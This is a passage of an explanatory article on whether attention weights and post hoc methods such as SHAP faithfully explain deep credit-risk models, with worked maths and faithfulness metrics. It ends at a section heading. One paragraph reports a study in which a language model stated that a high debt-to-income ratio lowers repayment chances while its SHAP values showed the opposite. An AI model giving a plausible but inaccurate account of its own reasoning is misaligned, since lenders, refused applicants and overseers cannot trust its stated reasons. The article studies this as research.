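# Intrinsic and post hoc interpretability in deep models for credit risk: can attention explain lending decisions?

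## Credit models, explanations and attention

A credit risk model estimates how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a debt. Banks use these estimates to approve or refuse loans, set interest rates and decide how much capital to hold against losses. Refused applicants, auditors and supervisors may want to know why a borrower received a particular estimate. With older models, they can find the answer in the formula. Deep neural networks, which some lenders now use on payment histories and text, have no formula that a person can usefully read. Many of these networks contain a component called attention, whose numbers look like an explanation of the estimate, but researchers disagree about how much they explain.

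### What a default model takes in and puts out

A credit model usually outputs a probability of default, which is its estimate of the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period. The period and the meaning of "fail" vary. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018) uses applications for home equity credit lines and counts a payment 90 days late as the bad outcome. *Look Who's Talking* (Crosato, Liberati and Repetto, 2021) covers Italian manufacturing firms and counts bankruptcy, liquidation, insolvency proceedings and unpaid debt.

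The inputs to credit models are mostly unsurprising. The home equity data describe an applicant's credit file, including months since the oldest account opened, the share of accounts never in arrears, the number of recent credit inquiries, and the fraction of revolving credit in use. Crosato and colleagues used nine indicators per firm from 2016, among them cash flow, sales and the ratio of debt to assets, to predict the firm's status in 2017. Only 1,807 of their 105,058 firms failed, so a model that classified every firm as safe would be right 98% of the time without identifying any failures. Because defaults are often rare like this, researchers tend to report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

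### A scorecard that explains itself

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) says that linear models are the only approach that could plausibly be called the industry standard. An invented scorecard with two features, utilisation and late payment, shows how linear models work. Utilisation is the fraction of the credit limit that the borrower has drawn. Late payment is 1 if the borrower recently paid late and 0 otherwise.

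$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 2 \times \text{utilisation} + 1.2 \times \text{recent late payment}$$

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of default. An applicant with utilisation of 0.9 and one recent late payment has log-odds of −3 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability of default.

This result needs no further method to explain it, because the whole score is the starting value of −3 plus 1.8 for utilisation and 1.2 for the late payment. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property in a model of LendingClub consumer loans with 24 features. Each coefficient times the applicant's value gives that feature's contribution, and the sum is complete and exact.

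The terms add up in log-odds, not probability, so the effect of the late payment's 1.2 on risk depends on utilisation. It raises the risk from about 5% to 14% for an applicant with zero utilisation, and from 23% to 50% for one with utilisation of 0.9. The contributions also depend on the point of comparison. The figures 1.8 and 1.2 compare the applicant with someone who has drawn nothing and never paid late. If the comparison is instead with a borrower who has utilisation of 0.4 and no late payment, utilisation contributes only 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the late payment becomes the larger reason.

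Correlated features cause a different problem, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) describe for linear models in general in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. If heavy users of credit also tend to pay late, several pairs of coefficients may fit the data almost equally well, so the fitted pair does not reliably show which feature matters more. The weighted sum still describes exactly what the model computed, but it is a much less reliable explanation of why borrowers default.

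### Why a deep network loses this property

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of what comes in and applies a non-linear function to it. One such unit is enough to break the scorecard's bookkeeping. Take an equally invented network:

$$h = \max(0,\; 2 \times \text{utilisation} + 1.2 \times \text{recent late payment} - 1.5)$$

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 2h$$

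For the applicant above, h is 1.5 and the log-odds are again 0, so the two models make the same prediction. Their predictions diverge for people who differ from this applicant in one respect.

| Utilisation | Late payment | Scorecard log-odds | Network log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.8 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the network, removing the late payment lowers the log-odds by 2.4 and removing the utilisation lowers them by 3. These effects sum to 5.4, but removing both features lowers the log-odds by only 3. Because the features interact, the late payment's contribution no longer has a single value, and dividing the 3 between the two features requires choosing a convention.

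Real networks repeat this step across many units and layers. In *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of explaining such networks to the number of parameters and their non-linear interactions. The network that Modarres and colleagues trained was tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 17 and 5 units, but even its weights could not be read as reasons. It classified 73% of held-out cases correctly, the same share as their logistic regression, which is a scorecard of the kind described above.

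### Why lenders use deep networks anyway

For years, the case for deep learning has been weak on ordinary tables, with one row per borrower and one column per feature. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, usually performed best. Banks seem to choose models accordingly. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 banks in European Central Bank workshops mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection, though it warns against generalising from so small a sample. The case for deep learning has since become slightly stronger. When Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 credit-default datasets, a pretrained network, TabPFN-3, had the highest average AUC, 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted trees.

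The case for attention is stronger with payment histories and text. To use a bank customer's transactions in a scorecard or a tree model, analysts must first summarise them as features such as average spending over three months. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, argue that this discards useful information: the order of events, the slow build-up of financial stress and the free-text description attached to each payment. Their employer, the digital bank Nubank, built nuFormer, a model that processes the transactions directly. It encodes each one as a short sequence of symbols for the direction and size of the amount, the date and the words of the description. A transformer, a type of network built largely from attention steps, processes the encoded transactions, and a second network handles 291 conventional features.

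The models predicted whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher, in relative terms, than that of boosted trees using only the conventional features. From a starting AUC of 0.75, that would be a gain of about 0.009. Braithwaite and colleagues put the improvement at three times that of a typical successful upgrade, and the bank now uses the model for more than 100 million customers. In a smaller experiment, the transformer using only the raw history did worse than the conventional features alone, but combining the two beat both.

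Other lenders and researchers are moving the same way. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that Revolut trained on banking event histories, with credit scoring among its uses. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) adds text and climate data to default prediction. The networks that are hardest to interpret are therefore becoming more common for the kinds of data where simple scorecards are least useful.

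### Two routes to an explanation

A model is intrinsically interpretable if the parts that compute its prediction can also serve as the explanation, as in a scorecard. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. The two dominant post hoc methods in credit are SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

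For the invented network, SHAP, a post hoc method, gives utilisation 1.8 and the late payment 1.2 if a missing feature counts as zero and contributions are averaged over the two possible orders. The scorecard gives the same figures, although the network responds quite differently when either feature changes. The numbers are correct under SHAP's convention, but a reader who took them for separate effects, as in the scorecard, would be wrong.

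In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against assuming that intrinsic explanations are trustworthy and post hoc ones suspect. In their view, "inherently interpretable" is a label that a designer attaches to a model, and it needs the same testing as any post hoc method. The test is trivial for the scorecard, since anyone can check the sum, but not for a network with one readable-looking part and many unreadable ones.

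The test should look for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did for a given input. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation looks to people. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. The idea is somewhat loose, since Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "reasoning process", whereas Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to its behaviour, which is easier to observe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe the process directly and so rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions.

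A credit example shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked three language models to estimate the chance that LendingClub borrowers would repay, and separately asked whether each feature helps or hurts. All three answered that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. But the SHAP values for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, indicated that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. The stated reason was plausible but, on this evidence, unfaithful. The evidence is limited because AlMarri and colleagues estimated the SHAP values from 250 loans with only four random feature orders each, and SHAP is itself a post hoc method. Still, a lender that copied the model's stated reason into a refusal letter would be taking a real risk, because US law requires the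 reasons given to be true.

### What attention computes

Attention is a step that blends several vectors into one. Suppose a network reads a borrower's payment history month by month. Its encoder, the part that turns raw inputs into internal vectors, produces a vector $h_i$ for each month $i$. The network then computes a score $s_i$ for each month, with a rule that it learned in training. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and these serve as the weights in an average:

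$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The $\alpha_i$ are the attention weights, and later layers compute the probability of default from the blended vector $c$. Transformers average a transformed version of each $h_i$, but the form is the same. If three months have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The inputs could also be transactions, words in a loan application or columns of a table.

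People understandably read these weights as reasons. Each input has one, they add up to 100%, and the model produces them for each borrower along with the prediction. The network also multiplies by them to make that prediction, unlike the coefficients that LIME fits afterwards. If the month with the 67% weight is the one with a missed payment, a credit officer will naturally conclude that the missed payment accounts for two thirds of the decision. It is less obvious which weights to read in a large model such as nuFormer, which has 16 parallel sets of weights in each of its 24 attention layers, or 384 sets in all.

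### Three claims about attention

Papers that recommend attention for credit decisions often fail to separate claims that need different evidence. One claim is that attention improves prediction. Researchers can test this by removing the attention step or replacing it with a plain average, retraining the network and comparing the accuracy. Comparing whole systems gives weaker evidence. nuFormer's 1.25% reflects the entire design, including the raw transaction data and joint training, and in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, attention-based networks rank both at the top and near the bottom.

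Another claim is that the attention weights are plausible, since they are concentrated on missed payments and high debt, and credit experts approve of them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval can show only that an explanation is plausible, because a person who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

For a refused applicant, the claim that matters is that the weights explain the model's decision. For this to be true, the 67% would have to explain the network's output as 1.8 and 1.2 explain the scorecard's. Neither of the other claims implies this. Attention can improve a network's predictions even if its weights mislead anyone who reads them, and the missed payment can get a large weight even if the later layers barely use it. Researchers once regarded attention as inherently interpretable, as Jacovi and Goldberg recount, but a series of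 studies in 2019 tested this assumption and cast doubt on it.

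## What an attention weight can express mathematically

Some of that doubt follows from the formula for a weighted average and needs no experiment. The simplest case is a network with a single attention step, whose blended vector goes straight into a linear formula for the log-odds. Real credit networks are more complicated, and most of the complications make the weights harder to interpret.

### Weight times value

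As before, $\alpha_i$ is the weight on month $i$, $h_i$ is that month's vector and $c$ is the blend. Let the log-odds of default be $z = b + w \cdot c$, where the network learns the vector $w$ and the number $b$ in training. Multiplying out the sum gives

$$z = b + w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i = b + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad v_i = w \cdot h_i$$

The value $v_i$ is what month $i$ would add to the log-odds if it had all the weight. The month's actual contribution to the log-odds is $\alpha_i v_i$, so the weight $\alpha_i$ is only one of two factors.

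Suppose a borrower paid two days late in March and missed the April payment. March has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while April has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2.0. Multiplying each weight by its value gives a contribution of 0.08 for March and 0.40 for April. A credit officer who read the weights would name March as the main reason, although April added five times as much to the score.

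For any one borrower, the weights are proportional to the contributions only if every month has the same value $v$. The weights then make no difference to the score, which is always $b + v$ because they sum to one. If the values are positive and vary little, the weights may still rank the months correctly, but that has to be checked for each network.

In transformers the values can vary enough to matter. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of the vectors that the attention weights multiply in BERT, a widely used language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. The typical spread was 22% of the average length. BERT put very large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the larger the weight on a marker, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words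 the correlation was only −0.06. Vector length is a cruder measure than $v_i$, since a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the output.

### Weights have no sign

The softmax produces only positive numbers, so a weight cannot show whether a month counted towards refusal or approval. If a month has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 2, it adds 1.4 to the log-odds. If the value is −2 instead, perhaps because the borrower repaid a large debt early, the month subtracts 1.4. A chart of the weights would look the same in both cases.

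In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) compared seven explanations of one prediction by a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. All seven gave the word "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative. The two explanations built from attention weights ranked "popular" highest, unlike the other five.

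### Contributions need a zero point

Multiplying the weight by the value restores the sign, but as with the scorecard, the contributions can change even when no borrower's score does. Adding 1 to both months' values and subtracting 1 from $b$ leaves every score the same, because the weights always sum to one. But the contributions change from 0.08 and 0.40 to 0.88 and 0.60, and March becomes the larger reason.

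Both pairs of numbers are exact. They differ in what a value of zero stands for, and the predictions give no reason to prefer either pair. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*). They argue that all such methods depend on choices of this kind and that studies should report them. For attention, a good zero point has a plain meaning, such as a month in which nothing happened.

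### What happens when the attention changes

The weights compete with one another, so raising one lowers the rest. A small rise in a month's attention score $s_i$ (often called a logit) changes the month's own weight at the rate $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ and every other weight $\alpha_j$ at the rate $-\alpha_i\alpha_j$. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding value and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i v_i - \alpha_i \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \alpha_i \Big( v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j v_j \Big)$$

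More attention to a month therefore raises the estimated risk only if the month's value is above the current weighted average, which is 0.48 in the example. Removing a month, so that the softmax redistributes its weight, gives another measure of its importance.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Rate of change in log-odds as its attention score rises | −0.304 | +0.304 |
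| Change in log-odds if the month is removed | +1.52 | −0.38 |

March has the larger weight and a small positive contribution, yet removing it would raise the log-odds by 1.52, because April would then have all the weight. March's importance could therefore be given as 0.8, 0.08 or −1.52, depending on whether it means the weight, the contribution or the effect of including March. Unlike the contributions, the last two rows do not depend on the zero point.

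Changing what happened in March would usually alter both its value and its attention score. Lopardo and colleagues derived the full gradient for a one-layer network with a linear output and several parallel sets of weights, called heads. The gradient has one term for the change in value and another for the change in attention, which contains the same difference between a value and the weighted average.

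Lopardo and colleagues also worked out what LIME measures in this network. LIME replaces words with a placeholder, and for long texts its coefficient for a word approaches 1.5 times the difference between two products, each averaged over the heads: the word's weight times its value, and the placeholder's weight times its value. They conclude that post hoc methods give more useful information than the weights do. This is true of the weights alone, but anyone who can read the weights can also compute the values, so the theorem is at least as good an argument for reporting the product. The theorem assumes that no word occurs twice and that the network has one layer, and they warn that it may not carry over to deeper networks.

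### Averages cannot count

Because attention averages vectors, a payment history consisting of one missed payment and a history consisting of three identical missed payments both produce the same blended vector, which is the vector for a missed payment. A scorecard could instead add 1.2 for each missed payment.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) formalized this observation in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proving that transformers cannot represent a sum of separate input effects across sequences of different lengths, except in trivial cases. The proof omits the position information that real transformers receive, so they also trained standard language models, which do receive it, on artificial texts in which each word added a fixed amount to the log-odds. When they repeated one word more and more often, the models' outputs hardly changed.

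The result matters less for an ordinary loan table because the number of columns $n$ is fixed. A network can give every column the weight $1/n$ and multiply each value by $n$, which turns the average back into a sum.

For text, Leemann and colleagues propose describing each word with two numbers, a value and an importance that determines the word's weight. They fit both after training, so the method is post hoc. When they removed up to ten words from a sentence, this description predicted the model's new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. On film reviews, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the word scores of a simple word-counting model, compared with 0.34 for the importances.

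### Different weights, same score

Different sets of weights can also produce the same score. If three months have values of 2, 1 and 0, the weights (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both give a score of 1, although the first set puts almost all the weight on the first and third months and the other puts almost all of it on the second month.

With $n$ inputs, there are $n$ weights, which must sum to one and produce the given score. Unless all the values are equal, these two equations leave $n-2$ free dimensions. The weights must also stay non-negative, which limits how far they can change. But softmax weights are all above zero, so they can always change at least slightly when $n$ is at least three. For a table with 24 features, the alternative sets of weights form a region with 22 dimensions.

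*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for transformers, where each head produces a vector instead of a single number. The weights are called identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A vector with $d$ components imposes up to $d$ equations on the $n$ weights, so at least $n-d-1$ free dimensions remain if that number is positive. BERT's heads have 64 components, so a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) leaves at least 63 free dimensions. For a table of 24 features, the formula guarantees none, so the head's output may determine the weights, but the final score, a single number, still does not.

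The non-uniqueness is a weaker objection to attention than the missing values are. For a given borrower, the trained network computes only one set of weights, which anyone with access to the network can read. The network may be unable to produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises the proof by Brunner and colleagues for ignoring how the network generates its weights, which restricts the possible sets. Still, changing the weights need not change the score, so a high weight on a month does not show that the score depended on that month. Experiments that swap the weights can measure how often this happens in trained networks.

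Two groups have tried to remove the ambiguity by keeping only the part of the weights that affects the output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part that the next step cancels and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights exactly for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. It also mostly removed the large weights on separator markers in the middle layers. However, effective attention can be negative, so it no longer gives each input a percentage share.

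In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) modify the calculation so that the results sum to one, but their proof that the results are never negative is wrong. With values of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, which sum to one and reproduce the original score of 1.97.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a feature

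So far each vector has stood for one month. In many networks it does not, because the encoder mixes the inputs before the attention step. A recurrent encoder reads the months in order and carries information forward. Consider a very simple one:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.9\,h_1 + x_2$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the borrower missed the payment in month $i$ and 0 otherwise. A borrower who missed only the first payment has $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.9$. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 and each $h_i$ serves directly as the value, the score rises by 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91. The second month has 90% of the weight and most of the contribution, although the borrower made that payment. The whole increase comes from the missed payment in the first month, so in this example even weight times value points to the wrong month. Some recurrent encoders also read the sequence backwards, so every vector can contain information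 from every month. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights agreed much better with other measures of importance when the encoder processed each word separately.

Transformers mix inputs through attention. After the first layer, the vector at the income column's position combines income with other columns, and the second layer mixes these combined vectors again. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much mixing occurs in BERT, on 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. After the first of the 12 layers, a token contributed a median of 30.6% to the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the median was 10.7%, and at 30% of positions some other token contributed more than the original token.

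The vectors keep some information about the tokens they came from: a linear formula could recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. But a vector that started out as "income" may also contain other information, and the attention weight applies to the whole vector.

### Several heads and several layers

A network with several attention heads has several weights for each input. Lopardo and colleagues describe the two common ways of combining them, taking the average or the maximum, and note that the results can differ greatly. Neither gives the input's contribution to the output, which in a one-layer network with a linear output is the sum over heads of each head's weight times its value. If two heads both give a month a weight of 0.9, but one gives it a value of 1 and the other a value of −1, the average weight is 0.9 and the total contribution is zero.

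For several layers, the best-known summary is attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It starts from the table of weights in each layer, $A_\ell$, averaged over heads, in which each row shows how one position draws on the others. Transformers also pass each vector directly to the next layer alongside the attention output. Rollout represents this shortcut by giving each position an extra share of itself, and then multiplies the layers together:

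$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_L)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_2)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_1)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, in which each position draws only on itself. Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all routes from an input to a final position, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they used gradients for the comparison instead of blanking out words, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

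Rollout's main simplification is leaving out the values. A month can have a large rollout score even if the output doesn't depend on it, and the scores have no sign. Rollout also gives the same explanation for default as for repayment, because the calculation doesn't use the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this last problem by combining attention with gradients for a chosen outcome.

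Depth causes another difficulty because each layer in the formula replaces the rows with averages of one another, so the rows of $R$ can become more and more alike. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied this in transformers for tables, training networks with 3 to 20 layers to predict age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. Accuracy hardly changed with depth, but half the largest total difference between any two rows fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to about 0.0000015 with 20. At 20 layers, rollout gives practically the same list of weights for every position.

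That common list agreed only partly with an approximation of SHAP. On average, the two methods shared between half and just over three quarters of their six highest-ranked features, but across all 72 features the rank correlation was close to zero. The data are medical and the approximation may have errors, so this does not establish how well rollout would work on loans. But a lender would use the same design, with one position per column, for a table of applicants. Biccari and colleagues also advise against treating rollout as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

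The weight times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is a closer counterpart to weight times value. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses this product as a first-order approximation. In the one-layer model above, the derivative is $v_i$, so the approximation is exact. In a deep network, it holds only as far as the output responds linearly to the weights, and it still refers to positions whose contents earlier layers have mixed. The paper also sets negative derivatives to zero, which discards evidence that an input lowered the score.

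### RETAIN: attention with a linear path to the output

These problems depend partly on the network's design. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built RETAIN, a network for medical records that avoids most of them by keeping the complicated computation out of the vectors it averages. Its input is a patient's series of visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A borrower's monthly record of missed payments, credit inquiries and new accounts would have the same form.

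RETAIN first turns visit $j$ into a vector with a linear formula, $e_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$, so each code has its own fixed vector and the visit's vector is their sum. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from latest to earliest. One produces an ordinary attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which can shrink or reverse each component of the visit's vector. The network multiplies these together, adds up the visits and applies a linear output:

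$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, (\beta_j \odot e_j), \qquad z = b + w \cdot c$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. No step mixes one visit's codes into another visit's vector, so the sum separates into one term for each code $k$ in each visit:

$$\text{contribution}_{j,k} = \alpha_j \; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]) \; x_{j,k}$$

Here $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the fixed vector for code $k$. The contributions are signed, and together with $b$ they sum exactly to the log-odds. An absent code contributes zero, because its $x_{j,k}$ is 0.

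The linear path barely reduced accuracy. RETAIN predicted heart failure in a study of 3,884 cases and 28,903 controls with an AUC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of the codes. For one patient, old skin conditions contributed little to the estimated risk, while recent heart conditions contributed a great deal. When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the patient's record, the drugs contributed negatively and the estimated risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%.

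Choi and colleagues suggest finding the influential visits by looking for the largest $\alpha_j$. This can fail because their formula multiplies $\alpha_j$ by other terms, so a visit with a large $\alpha_j$ contributes little if the product of those terms is small. Summing the contributions of the visit's codes is safer.

A more serious limit is that the formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, although both depend on the whole record. Removing a code removes its contribution but may also change the weights on everything else. A test by Choi and colleagues suggests that this effect can be large. When they reversed the order of one patient's visits, the estimated risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. The codes and their vectors stayed the same, so the entire fall came from changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Although the contributions account exactly for the score RETAIN gave this patient, they do not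 predict the score for a patient with a slightly different record.

### When attention gives exact contributions

An attention network allows exact contributions to the log-odds under these conditions:

- Each vector in the average comes from a single input, or from a linear formula that keeps the inputs separable. Mixing may occur only in the side computation that sets the weights.
- Every step from the average to the log-odds is linear. A hidden layer in between would make the inputs interact, as in the small network that gave the late payment no single contribution.
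- The explanation reports the weight times the value, summed over all heads, instead of the weight.
- The zero point has a stated meaning.

RETAIN meets the first two conditions by design and the other two with its contribution formula. A network with a recurrent encoder fails the first condition, and a standard multilayer transformer fails the first two. Processing the weights further cannot fix this, because the inputs have already interacted by the time the network computes its score.

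Even under all four conditions, the contributions describe the score only at the weights the network computed for that applicant. They would also predict the effect of changing one input only if the weights were the same for every applicant and each value depended on its own input alone. The network would then be an additive model, and its attention weights would be ordinary coefficients.

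## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Few credit networks meet the conditions for computing exact contributions. For the others, researchers have to test an explanation by changing the applicant's record, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. There is no known correct explanation of a deep network to compare against, so every test relies on an assumption about what a faithful explanation would predict, and different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions.

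### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the outcome being explained, here the probability of default for a refused applicant with record $x$. Let $R$ be the set of features in the explanation, $x_{\setminus R}$ the record without those features, and $x_R$ the record with only those features.

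$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

An explanation scores well when comprehensiveness is high, meaning that removing the named features lowers the estimated risk a lot, and sufficiency is low, meaning that those features alone keep the risk almost where it was. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the supposed reasons for refusal makes the applicant look riskier.

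Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk at 0.80 and the explanation attributes this to utilisation. Removing utilisation lowers the risk only to 0.75, because the card balance is still in the record and carries much the same information. With utilisation alone, the risk is 0.78. The explanation therefore scores poorly on comprehensiveness (0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, where higher is better) but well on sufficiency (0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, where lower is better).

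Both results are correct. Utilisation alone is enough to produce a high estimate, but the estimate stays high without it because balance can take its place. An explanation that named both features might do well on both measures, since removing both would leave no substitute.

If an explanation ranks features instead of selecting a short set, someone has to decide how many of the top features to include. DeYoung and colleagues either used the typical length of passages marked by human annotators or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These percentages suit long texts better than loan tables, since the top 1% of a table with 24 features is less than one feature. The scores also depend on the model, so DeYoung and colleagues compared them with scores for randomly ordered words. A comprehensiveness of 0.05 would look better if removing a random feature changed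 the predicted risk by only 0.001.

### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an explanation only to pick out features. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also tests the numbers. It treats the attributions $\phi$ as predictions of how much the score will change for each unit of change in a feature:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

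Here $I$ is a change to the record, drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The first term is the predicted change in the score and the bracket is the actual change, so infidelity is the average squared difference between them, and zero is a perfect score.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on which input changes are tested. In the invented two-feature network from earlier, SHAP assigns 1.8 to utilisation and 1.2 to the late payment, which add up to the drop of 3 in the log-odds when both are removed. Another explanation could report the effect of removing each feature separately, 3 for utilisation and 2.4 for the late payment. Those values match the single removals but add up to more than the effect of removing both.

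| Explanation | Infidelity when removing one feature at a time | Infidelity when removing both |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (1.8 and 1.2) | 1.44 | 0 |
| Separate effects (3 and 2.4) | 0 | 5.76 |

Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of this result. The effects of removing each feature separately minimise infidelity if the test removes one feature at a time, and gradients minimise it in the limit of very small changes to one feature. Shapley values minimise it if the test removes groups of features with a particular set of weights. In the two-feature network, those weights require the attributions to add up to 3 and, within that constraint, to be as close as possible to 3 and 2.4, which gives 1.8 and 1.2. A researcher who chooses the changes used in the test therefore partly chooses which explanation scores best, perhaps without noticing.

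### A proof that the three measures can reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent, that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency using each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

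| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is best on one measure. The one in the top row gives the separate effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, because feature 1 raises the score mostly in combination with the others. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. One example is enough for the proof, but it does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

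### Tests of rank and sign

Jain and Wallace, among others, remove each input in turn and calculate the rank correlation between the resulting changes in the model's output and the explanation's scores. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies a related measure to tables, the faithfulness estimate, which also runs from −1 to 1. A high correlation shows that the explanation orders the features by their separate effects, but a low one may only mean that several features overlap. In the case above, utilisation and balance would both have small separate effects, so an explanation that correctly treated the pair as the main reason would score lower.

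Rank correlation often uses the size of each effect and ignores its direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, therefore propose a test of sign. They take the feature with the largest weight in absolute value, call the weight $w^*$, remove the feature and record a violation if

$$w^* \times \big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus *})\big] < 0$$

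The attention weights in the earlier two-month example fail this test, because March has the larger weight but removing it raises the log-odds. Weight times value passes, because it makes April the main reason and removing April lowers the log-odds. Failing is fairly strong evidence against reading a weight as a reason for refusal, but passing is only weak evidence in favour. The test checks one feature, and a tiny effect in the right direction counts as much as a large one.

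### Retraining, random parameters and synthetic data

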